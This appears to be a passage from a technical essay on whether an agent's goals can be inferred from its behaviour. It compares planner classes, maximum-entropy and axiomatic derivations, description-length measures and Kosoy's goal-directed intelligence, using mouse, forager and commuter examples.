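| Planner class | Planner that ignores the utility | Utility that stores the policy | Reversed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
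| Exact optimiser | no | yes | no |
| Error-rate planner, any ε | only by choosing at random | yes | yes, with two actions |
| Boltzmann-rational chooser, β ≥ 0 | only by choosing at random | yes | no |
| Boltzmann-rational chooser, any β | only by choosing at random | yes | yes |
| Search, heuristic fixed in advance | no | yes | no |
| Search, any heuristic | yes | yes | yes |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. If the researcher may choose any heuristic, the heuristic can outweigh the utility function and determine every move.

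Every class in the table allows a utility function that stores the policy. For an exact optimiser, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) constructs one for any set of permitted actions in each situation by scoring those actions 0 and all others −1. A search needs to look only one step ahead to find a permitted action. For a Boltzmann-rational chooser with β = 1, the utility function U(s, a) = ln π(a | s) reproduces the exact probabilities of any policy that gives every action some chance.

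Storing the policy in the utility function should save no bits, but it can appear to if the baseline can't store a policy too. A table of the robot's moves takes 2,048 bits, while encoding the moves as uniformly random takes 2 bits a step. If the robot wanders through the same cells for 5,000 steps, the stored utility appears to save nearly 8,000 bits over the uniform baseline, but it saves nothing over a baseline that contains the same table.

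MEG's baseline is uniform chance, which is why MacDermott and colleagues leave out the system's actions and let utilities depend only on states.

Counting the adjustable numbers shows why this works. With 1,024 cells and four moves, a random policy has three free probabilities per cell, or 3,072 in all. A utility function over cells and moves has 4,096 numbers, enough to fit any of these policies with 1,024 to spare. The spare numbers correspond to a known ambiguity. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, a Boltzmann-type chooser that discounts the future by γ per step behaves the same if we add

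Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

to its utility, where s′ is the next state and Φ assigns any number to each state. That gives one free number per cell, and it is the general form of the toll and refund in the mouse's corridor. A utility function over cells alone has only 1,024 numbers, so most policies are out of its reach.

For example, a mouse runs round three rooms, from A to B to C and back to A, although from each room it could go to either of the others or stay put. Because every room is within reach from everywhere, a utility function over rooms makes the same room the best choice everywhere, so it can't explain the running in circles. If the "state" includes a clock, the utility function can reward room A at the first step, B at the second and C at the third, but then it is just storing the policy again. Without the clock, though, a utility function over rooms also can't explain a guard dog that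 patrols the same route for a reason.

Utilities over states can also be easier to infer. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, behaviour determines them up to a constant unless some non-constant Φ makes the added term depend on the current state alone. This happens if a lift carries the mouse to the other floor after every step, whatever the mouse does. We then can't learn which floor the mouse prefers, because it never gets to choose between them.

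Even with a fixed planner, someone still has to say what the states are. For example, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* asks whether receiving the legal rights to cheese would satisfy a goal of obtaining it.

### Reversed utilities

An exact optimiser of −U does the opposite of an exact optimiser of U, so behaviour can distinguish U from −U. It can also do so when the planner is Boltzmann-rational with β ≥ 0. If the mouse favours the cheese, the best β for "avoid the cheese" is zero, which gives no compression saving. If β can be negative, only the product of β and U matters, so U and −U fit equally well.

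MEG allows negative values of β. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and a mouse that always misses the cheese isn't missing it by accident. They note that the score could be made negative whenever the policy does worse than chance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* uses a signed measure like this, in which worse-than-random performance counts as "anti-goal-directedness". Without a signed score, a high MEG score for cheese shows that the mouse's behaviour is related to cheese, but we need the sign of β to know whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it.

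If the planner's beliefs are unconstrained, opposite utility functions can fit the same action even when the planner must maximise. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and trust the odds, which favour her hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and trust his confident manner, which suggests that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two utility functions are opposites, but in both cases she chooses sensibly given her estimate of Bob's cards. A measurement therefore has to fix her beliefs as well as her planner, or count the bits needed to state them.

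### Noise that fits anything

Economists met the same problem in models of noisy choice. In a quantal response model, each action's payoff receives a random shock, and the player takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and share a particular bell-like distribution, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula. In equilibrium, each player responds noisily to the others' actual behaviour. These models fitted laboratory data so well that some economists wanted them to replace the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody makes mistakes, as the standard benchmark.

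Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in a given game that gives every action a positive probability, if the researcher may choose the distribution of the shocks. A good fit may therefore mean very little. This remains true if the shocks must be independent and average zero, or if they must all have the same distribution but may be correlated.

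*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a simple example with one player and two options, worth 1 and 2. Only the worse option is subject to a random shock, which equals +2 with probability p and −2p/(1 − p) otherwise, so it averages zero. The player chooses the worse option whenever the shock is +2, which raises its value to 3, and so chooses it with probability p. If p = 0.99, the other possible shock is −198, and the player chooses the worse option 99% of the time. In this model, unbiased noise is therefore enough to explain why a player almost always chooses the worse option.

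Haile and colleagues note that if the payoffs are unknown, behaviour in a single game therefore contains no information about them. They propose restricting the noise, for instance by requiring it to stay the same when the payoffs change, and testing the model across several games. The Boltzmann formula also restricts the noise. With three actions, a player's behaviour has two free probabilities, but for known payoffs the formula allows only the points on a curve.

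Goeree and colleagues instead propose four axioms. The most important here is that better actions must be more likely than worse ones. This excludes absurd planners, such as those with rigged shocks or reversed utilities, but it can also exclude real ones, such as the mouse that settles for the crumb on maze nights.

### Paying for every adjustable part

A record of 100 two-way choices can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms. For one utility function to fit all of them exactly, the planner class needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic planners, and picking one of those takes 100 bits. The description is then no shorter than the record if we count these bits, but if we leave them out, every utility function fits every record without adding to the description's length.

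The same reasoning covers smaller amounts of freedom. To save s bits on a record of n binary choices, a description must be at most n − s bits long. A prefix code has at most 2^(n−s) strings that short, so at most a fraction 2^(−s) of all records can have one. A system that chooses by flipping coins therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of saving 10 bits or more, however many planners the class contains. But if we leave k bits of the planner uncounted, the limit rises to 2^(k−s). With ten uncounted yes-or-no decisions about a search procedure, the limit for a 10-bit saving reaches 1, so it no longer protects against a lucky saving of that size.

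As a working rule, the description length should include the bits needed to specify every part of the planner that may vary, including the heuristic, the shape of the noise, the beliefs and the sign of β. This includes parameters that researchers fit anew in each condition. Haile and colleagues report that studies of quantal response typically estimate a new noise parameter for each version of a game. At ½ log₂ T bits per parameter fitted to T choices, ten versions with 100 choices each require 33 bits in total, compared with 5 bits for one parameter shared by all 1,000 choices.

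Including the planner's description length in the total keeps the compression saving from being overstated, but it doesn't identify the utility function. Even when their full description length is counted, the degenerate planner-utility pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair.

### What simplicity can still predict

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that this hardly matters for prediction. All the tied pairs return the same policy, so any of them can be used to predict what the commuter will do tomorrow. Simplicity also helps when we have seen only part of the policy. After 100 choices, the shortest description of the forager was "food, with a two-step search", which gives a definite prediction of what will happen if the forager has more time to search.

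The same construction also works in physics. Physicists divide the history of the world into laws and initial conditions. A "law" that ignored the initial conditions and wrote out the whole history would be at most slightly longer than the shortest correct theory, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison shows that a near-tie in length doesn't by itself rule out simplicity as a criterion, because a strict preference for the shortest description may still pick the right one.

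Someone who knew everything the commuter would ever do, in every situation, would still have to decide whether she left the umbrella at home by mistake or because she wanted to, whereas a physicist who knew every event, including the result of every possible experiment, would have nothing left to predict. More experiments on the commuter don't settle this, because the policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann define it, already covers every situation, even those in which somebody manipulates or coerces her. If the forager goes to the far food when it has more time, a degenerate planner can store that fact as well.

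*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still treats the problem as unsolved when behaviour is the only evidence, and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the utility function is already known. Knowing the utility function on those tasks adds the kind of information Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary, an assumption about the planner or the utility function that doesn't come from watching the system.

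## Whether a planner class can be chosen without begging the question

A researcher might defend a two-step search for the forager by arguing that it obviously wants the far food and must have failed to see it. Another might defend an exact optimiser by arguing that the forager obviously doesn't care about food that far away. Both arguments assume an answer about what the forager wants, which the measurement was meant to provide. To avoid begging the question, a reason for choosing a planner class has to hold whatever the system wants.

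### Counting the planner's bits in a universal language

One proposal avoids choosing a class by admitting every planner that a computer can run. We write each one in a general-purpose programming language and add the program's length to the total. An exact optimiser is then a short program, and a search with an elaborate heuristic is a longer one.

This replaces the choice of a class with the choice of a language, and the *invariance theorem* limits how much that matters. Suppose that an interpreter for Python, written in LISP, takes a bits. Any Python program becomes a LISP program if we put the interpreter in front of it, so no object's shortest description is more than a bits longer in LISP than in Python. If an interpreter in the other direction takes b bits, then for every object x

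−b ≤ K_LISP(x) − K_Python(x) ≤ a.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the same two languages as its example and says that the constant may be large but does not matter for long enough strings.

A measurement compares two descriptions, and the gap between their lengths can change by as much as a + b. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Andrey Kolmogorov as expecting description lengths in reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. For the forager, "food" with a two-step search leads "food within two steps" by only 2 bits.

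We have already seen a language rigged to make one chosen pair a single digit long. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) gives a general recipe for changing an existing language so that a very short code runs one chosen long program. Whatever that program produces then takes only a few bits to describe, and everything else works as before. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the dependence on the machine a fundamental problem for short sequences. Ordinary languages do something similar when they come with libraries. A built-in routine for solving the Bellman equation gives exact optimisers short descriptions, and a built-in depth-limited search does the same for bounded planners. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) treats it as an open question whether some universal machine is more natural than the rest.

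A longer record helps only with some disagreements. Under an error-rate planner, "food" has a mismatch of 0.61 bits per choice and "food within two steps" has none, so about 330 choices would outweigh even a language that favoured "food" by 200 bits. But the 2-bit gap between the forager's two best descriptions never grows, so the choice of language settles disagreements like that one, which are the kind that made the planner class a problem.

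### Deriving the planner from maximum entropy

According to MacDermott and colleagues, one difference between MEG and the earlier work of Orseau and colleagues is that MEG's model of behaviour follows from a principle. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) goes further and claims that maximum entropy can model a person who settles for "good enough" without any other assumption about how the person chooses.

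The derivation needs a statistic to hold fixed while we make the choices as random as possible. Fixing the expected utility gives the Boltzmann-rational chooser, as we saw earlier. Suppose that we know instead only how often the system takes one of its m optimal actions, namely with probability 1 − ε. The entropy of its choice among n actions is

H = h(ε) + (1 − ε) × H(among optimal actions) + ε × H(among other actions),

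where h(ε) is the entropy of whether it errs. Since ε is fixed, only the entropy within each group can vary, and it is largest when the probability is spread evenly. Each optimal action then gets (1 − ε)/m and each other action ε/(n − m). This is exactly the error-rate planner that Orseau and colleagues used.

Maximum entropy therefore supports both planners equally well, and the choice between them depends on which statistic is fixed. Fixing another statistic would give another planner. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* takes its idea of "good enough" from Herbert Simon, who proposed that people pick an option above some threshold rather than the best one, but it applies the threshold to the average. If we instead require every choice to be above the threshold, the most random policy picks evenly among the acceptable options. With a threshold of −2, the commuter on a wet morning takes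 the light and heavy umbrellas equally often and never goes without, whereas the Boltzmann-rational chooser with β = 0.2 goes without on 7% of such mornings.

It also matters which situations we average over. The mouse with the crumb and the cheese gets an average utility of 2 over all its nights, and fixing that average gives β = 0, which predicts nothing. If we fix a separate average for each kind of night, it is 3 in the corridor, the highest possible, and 1 in the maze, the lowest possible. The best β is then infinity on corridor nights and minus infinity on maze nights. The planner predicts every turn, but it does so by treating the mouse as perfectly rational in the corridor and perfectly perverse in the maze.

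Even the formula for entropy is a choice. Without a formula, we can say that one policy is more uncertain than another if we can reach it by moving probability from likelier options to less likely ones, so that they become more equal. If we start from the error-rate planner's choices on a wet morning (80%, 10% and 10%), any such move takes probability away from the light umbrella and raises the average loss, so no policy with the same loss is more uncertain. No policy with that loss is more uncertain than the Boltzmann-rational chooser's (51%, 42% and 7%) either, but the Boltzmann policy has the higher Shannon entropy. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) argues that the habit of using Shannon's formula has given the Boltzmann distribution a "somewhat artificially prominent role" in several sciences. This complaint has less force for a measure that counts bits, because Shannon's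 entropy is the average length of the best code.

### Deriving the planner from axioms

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, starts from conditions on how an agent should choose. The central one, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires the ratio between the probabilities of two actions to depend only on the difference in their values, and not on what else is available. Let ψ(d) be the ratio for a difference of d. If action a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂, then multiplying the two ratios gives the ratio of a to c, so

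ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂).

If better actions must also be likelier, the only solutions are ψ(d) = exp(βd) with a positive β, which is the Boltzmann formula.

An error-rate planner violates the condition. With an error rate of 20%, the commuter takes the heavy umbrella as often as none at all while the light one is available. If she loses the light one, the heavy one becomes the best option and she takes it four times as often as none. With β = 0.2, a Boltzmann-rational chooser prefers the heavy umbrella to none by a factor of 6 in both cases. Pitis suggests testing for violations by adding or removing other actions and watching how often the system chooses one remaining action relative to another. If the other actions don't affect what those two lead to, a change in the ratio rules out a Boltzmann-rational chooser whatever its utility function, so the test doesn't require knowing that function.

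Passing the test would not establish the class. With only two actions, any increasing function of the difference in value satisfies the condition, and nearly all the choices of the commuter, the mouse and the forager were between two actions. The condition also excludes resource-bounded search from the start. Crumb and cheese are worth the same on every night, but the mouse's preference between them changes with the maze. The condition also brings back the problem of near-duplicate options, seen earlier with the paths around an obstacle. No axiom determines β either.

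Pitis offers the axioms as advice for designing agents rather than as a description of them. The difference shows in the entropy bonus that made the mouse prefer the room with two good doors. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of having a choice, and derives its size from a further axiom, under which an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose without that action. With β = ln 4, closing one of the two doors lowers the room's value from 1.5 to 1. The resulting formula for an action's probability, 1 − exp(−β × loss), then gives 0.5, which matches the probability of each door.

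Pitis treats including the bonus as a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose. Nobody designed the mouse, so we would have to find out whether it values that ability, which is a question about its utility function.

### Averaging over the classes

If no class deserves to be preferred, we can use them all. Give class k a weight w_k, with the weights adding up to 1, and let the probability of a record be the weighted average of its probabilities under the classes. An average of this kind is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every class k

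length under the average ≤ length under class k + log₂(1/w_k).

Averaging over N equally weighted classes gives a description at most log₂ N bits longer than the best class gives, which is 2 bits for the four classes here. The best description of the forager took between 13 and 18 bits, depending on the class. Averaging over every planner and utility function in that comparison gives about 14.6 bits, which saves about 85 of the 100 bits. Critics who prefer a different class therefore can't claim that it would have changed the saving much.

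Averaging also settles some disputes about the goal. Suppose the only candidate goals are "food" and "water", and the only classes are error-rate planners and Boltzmann-rational choosers. Water under the Boltzmann class has the shortest description by 18 bits, so it gets nearly all the weight, and two researchers who had been growing more confident of opposite answers would now agree. Their answer would still depend on which classes they included. If they added the two-step search, "food" would lead by 43 bits.

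With all four classes and all four utility functions, "food" gets about 75% of the weight and "food within two steps" about 25%. More choices of the same kind would not change this split, because the two goals predict the same choices. Orseau and colleagues point out that the initial weights quickly lose their influence as the record grows when one averages over programs in this way, but this applies to the predictions, not to the split between these two goals.

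The split therefore depends on the weights. If exact optimisers get eight times the weight of each other class, "food within two steps" rises to about two thirds. Dividing the planners into classes differently can have the same effect, even if every class has equal weight. A researcher who lists ten search algorithms as ten classes, beside one class for each of the other planners, gives search ten thirteenths of the total weight.

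### Asking how hard it would be to do as well

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure of "goal-directed intelligence" that has no planner in it. It asks how complex any policy would have to be to do at least as well as the observed one. Let ζ be a *prior*, meaning the beliefs about the environment that a system starts with. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility satisfies

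K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here ζ₀ is Solomonoff's prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment and more to simpler ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which we earlier called the mismatch. It penalises the prior we attribute to the system for departing from ζ₀. The penalty is infinite if that prior rules out anything ζ₀ allows, so we can't explain a policy by saying the system is certain that any other behaviour would be a disaster.

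The degenerate pairs do not score well under this definition. A utility function that stores the policy is about as complex as the policy, so g is near zero. If the system does well on a utility function, it does badly on the reversed function, and some very simple policy will do at least as well as the system there.

Because the observed policy is one of the policies π′, g never exceeds K(π) − K(U), so simple behaviour never scores high. The forager's policy takes about 13 bits to describe and "food" takes 10, so its score is at most about 3 bits plus a constant, even though describing the forager by its goal saves 87 bits over coin flips. That saving measures how well the goal predicts the behaviour, while g measures how hard it would be to achieve the goal as well as the system does.

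Kolmogorov complexity makes the second question too easy, because a short program that searches every line of play can match any chess grandmaster. Kosoy's bounded version replaces K with a cost that adds up five resources:

- the length of the program that produces the policy
- the time the policy needs to act
- the memory it needs to act
- the time the program needs to produce the policy
- the memory it needs to produce the policy

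For a trained system, the last two are roughly the resources used in training, and the two before them are those used in running the result. The measure takes the logarithms of times and gives each resource a weight, with length weighted at 1. The exhaustive chess search is a low-complexity rival to the grandmaster if acting time has a weight of zero, but not if it has a weight of 1. Kosoy argues that raising the weights can lower a score by at most a constant, but it can raise one a great deal, and the behaviour doesn't determine what the weights should be.

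Kosoy claims that changing the language alters g only by a constant, as with Kolmogorov complexity. This is an advantage over Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. If the language is contrived enough, the agent that scores highest on their measure may repeat one action forever because it expects any other action to lead to permanently low reward. Under Kosoy's unbounded definition, if no computable policy can match the observed one, its g is infinite in every language. But any system that a computer can imitate has a finite g, so a constant of a few hundred bits still matters for such systems.

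One conjecture about whether a single utility function results is that very intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions. The formal version starts with a utility function, a prior and a small tolerance δ. For some sufficiently large g, if a policy scores at least g with both this pair and a second pair, then a policy that is optimal for the second pair should fall at most δ short of the optimum for the first. The two utility functions could still differ, but a helper who acted on the wrong one would do little harm. This would answer Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound for sufficiently intelligent systems. Kosoy later judged the formal statement false but left open that another version might work.

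*measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* similarly starts by defining intelligence, as the tendency to achieve things that are useful for almost any goal, such as gathering energy. It then looks for changes to an agent that leave its intelligence the same. Turning a maker of paperclips into a maker of staples is such a change, so the two seem to differ in their goals. But a very impatient agent would neglect to gather energy, so it would count as less intelligent. By this standard, a forager that wanted only nearby food would also be less intelligent, so the boundary between planner and utility function depends partly on how we define intelligence.

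### Looking at the system's limits and its insides

Facts about a system's machinery can rule out some planners without any assumption about goals, but they give little evidence about which of the remaining ones the system uses. On maze nights, 39 positions lie closer to the mouse than the cheese does. If the mouse's brain can examine fewer than 40 positions before it has to move, a nearest-first search can't find the cheese, and turning left is no evidence that the mouse prefers crumbs. If it can examine 1,000, we don't know whether the mouse ignored the cheese or stopped searching early.

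Some researchers fill this gap by assuming that a system makes the best possible use of its limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this idea for humans, whose biases might have been efficient shortcuts in their ancestors' environment. They object that working this out in practice seems extremely difficult, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. The second objection applies beyond humans, because a use of computation can only be best for some utility function, so we can't make the assumption before taking the measurement.

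Limits on the planner class can also come from experiments, such as the separate capability tests in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. A score above 1 on that paper's measure shows that the researchers misjudged the capabilities, so some errors in the limits can be detected. But the researchers set the task, so they know which goal they are testing for. To test how deep a wild forager can search in a maze, they would have to put something it wants at the end, which requires already knowing something about its goals.

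The other possibility is to read the planner off the system's internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, the poker player we met earlier, by writing out two programs that she might be running:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | her cards and the board | Bob's behaviour |
| Calls if the chance is | above one half | below one half |
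| Apparent aim | winning money | letting Bob win |

Both programs call when Alice has a full house and Bob is confident. Someone who could read the code would say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the number labelled as Alice's chance of winning in the second program is really Bob's. She then calls when she thinks Bob will lose, presumably because she takes his confidence for a bluff, and she wants the money after all. One wrong label reverses the utility function, and the variables in a brain have no labels.

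Even correctly labelled code can fail to separate an agent's goal from its planner. Suppose the forager's code contains a loop that checks every place within two steps and picks the one with the most food. This code fits "food, with a two-step search" and "food within two steps" equally well. It would help to know whether the forager searches farther when it has more time, but we could test that without looking at the code.

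*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that different systems can implement the same goal in entirely different ways. In an experiment meant to show this, up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and classifiers were then trained to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside in general, since raw weights are especially hard to interpret, and the gridworld study by Arghal and colleagues did recover a rough map from a model's activations. A second objection is harder to settle by experiment. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, with nothing inside it that represents cheese. Looking inside the mouse would then show how it searches, but what it is searching for depends partly on which yellow things are in its surroundings.

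### Saying what counts as an error

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which utility functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They see this as an instance of Hume's point that statements about what is don't imply what ought to be. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Since the no-free-lunch theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't get from watching behaviour.

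One such assumption is that if a system reverses a choice when it has more time to think, the earlier choice was an error. If the forager goes to the far food once it has more time, the assumption implies that it wanted that food all along. A degenerate planner could store both choices, but the assumption excludes that explanation. The assumption doesn't mention food, so it doesn't beg the question about this particular forager. But it does require that more thinking brings behaviour closer to what a system wants, which isn't always true. A shopper who would have walked past a shop if he were in a hurry may, with an hour to spend inside, talk himself into buying something he never uses.

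We can state the strength of an assumption in bits. Suppose we believe, before seeing any choices, that an animal is 100 times as likely to want food in general as to want only food within two steps. This adds log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, to the lead of "food", raising it from 2 bits to 8.6. If a reversed utility function has a 20-bit advantage in the language, excluding it may take odds of a million to one. Most people would readily give such odds against the theory that the commuter loves getting soaked and always does the opposite of what she wants.

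People don't always agree this well. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If we let their judgement define what an error is, a choice can stop being a mistake once a participant hears an argument for it.

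### Accepting that the answer is relative

In their paper, subtitled "A Relative Definition of Agency", Orseau and colleagues argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of description. They suggest that the prior could even reflect the observer's computational limits.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends this to every part of the concept of agency. Under the definition it uses, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to its inputs. The paper argues that each of these requires a prior commitment, and calls the four commitments together a *reference frame*. Goals require one because anything can be said to have them. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to want 20°, and a rock to want to convince everyone that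 it is a rock. Some principle has to rule out such goals as meaningless, and the paper includes Occam's razor and maximum entropy among those people have tried. On this account, a planner class is part of the reference frame.

In physics, we can name a frame and also convert measurements between frames. For example, a formula converts a passenger's speed relative to a train into their speed relative to the ground. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* acknowledges that nobody has yet defined its frames mathematically, so there is no general formula for converting goals. The forager example suggests what one could look like, since moving the horizon from the planner to the utility function changed "food" into "food within two steps" and added 2 bits. The paper also leaves open how to choose a frame, though it mentions predictive power as a possible criterion. Using that criterion would take us back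 to comparing code lengths across classes.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* is more sceptical. It argues that if several accounts of a system's goals predict equally well, all of them are valid, and a measurement reveals only how well the system fits the modelling framework. The essay recommends watching behaviour in realistic simulations without attributing goals. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) likewise objects that interpretations depend on the level of agency the observer assumes in advance, but it calls for another kind of theory, one that also covers how a system initiates its own acts.

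Disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no right answer. People long disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion, and one side turned out to be right. The case for relativity is stronger when no possible observation could distinguish two accounts, as with a utility function and its reverse under an unrestricted planner, than when an experiment could distinguish them but nobody has run it.

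### How the proposals compare

A reason for choosing a planner class would be convincing if the result didn't depend on the language or on who is measuring, and if it singled out one utility function.

| Ground | Independent of language? | Independent of observer? | One utility function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal language | Up to a constant, perhaps hundreds of bits | Yes, given a language | No, near-ties remain |
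| Maximum entropy or axioms | Yes, for the form of the planner | No, they must agree on what to fix and how to count actions | Often, but it may be the wrong one |
| Averaging over classes | Up to a constant | No, they must agree on the list and the weights | No, the weight can stay split |
| Kosoy's measure | Up to a constant, or fully if g is infinite | Yes, given the prices | Conjectured for very intelligent systems |
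| Known limits and internals | Yes, for physical limits | Mostly, but they must agree on what the parts mean | Sometimes |
| Normative assumptions | Yes, if strong enough to outweigh the constant | No, only among people who share them | Yes, if strong enough |
| Relativity | No | No | One for each frame at best |

None of them has all three properties. Physical limits and Pitis's test with added or removed actions come closest to depending on neither the language nor the observer, and they can rule out planner classes without reference to the goal. But neither narrows the remaining classes to one. When those classes predict the same behaviour but imply different goals, choosing between them requires an assumption about what systems tend to want or what counts as a mistake.

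Researchers can still eliminate the classes that fail the tests, average over the others, and make any normative assumption visible by stating it separately as odds. For the forager, the assumption that animals rarely want only nearby food raises the odds for "food" from about 3:1 to about 300:1. A reader who rejects this assumption can divide the odds by 100 and keep the rest of the measurement.
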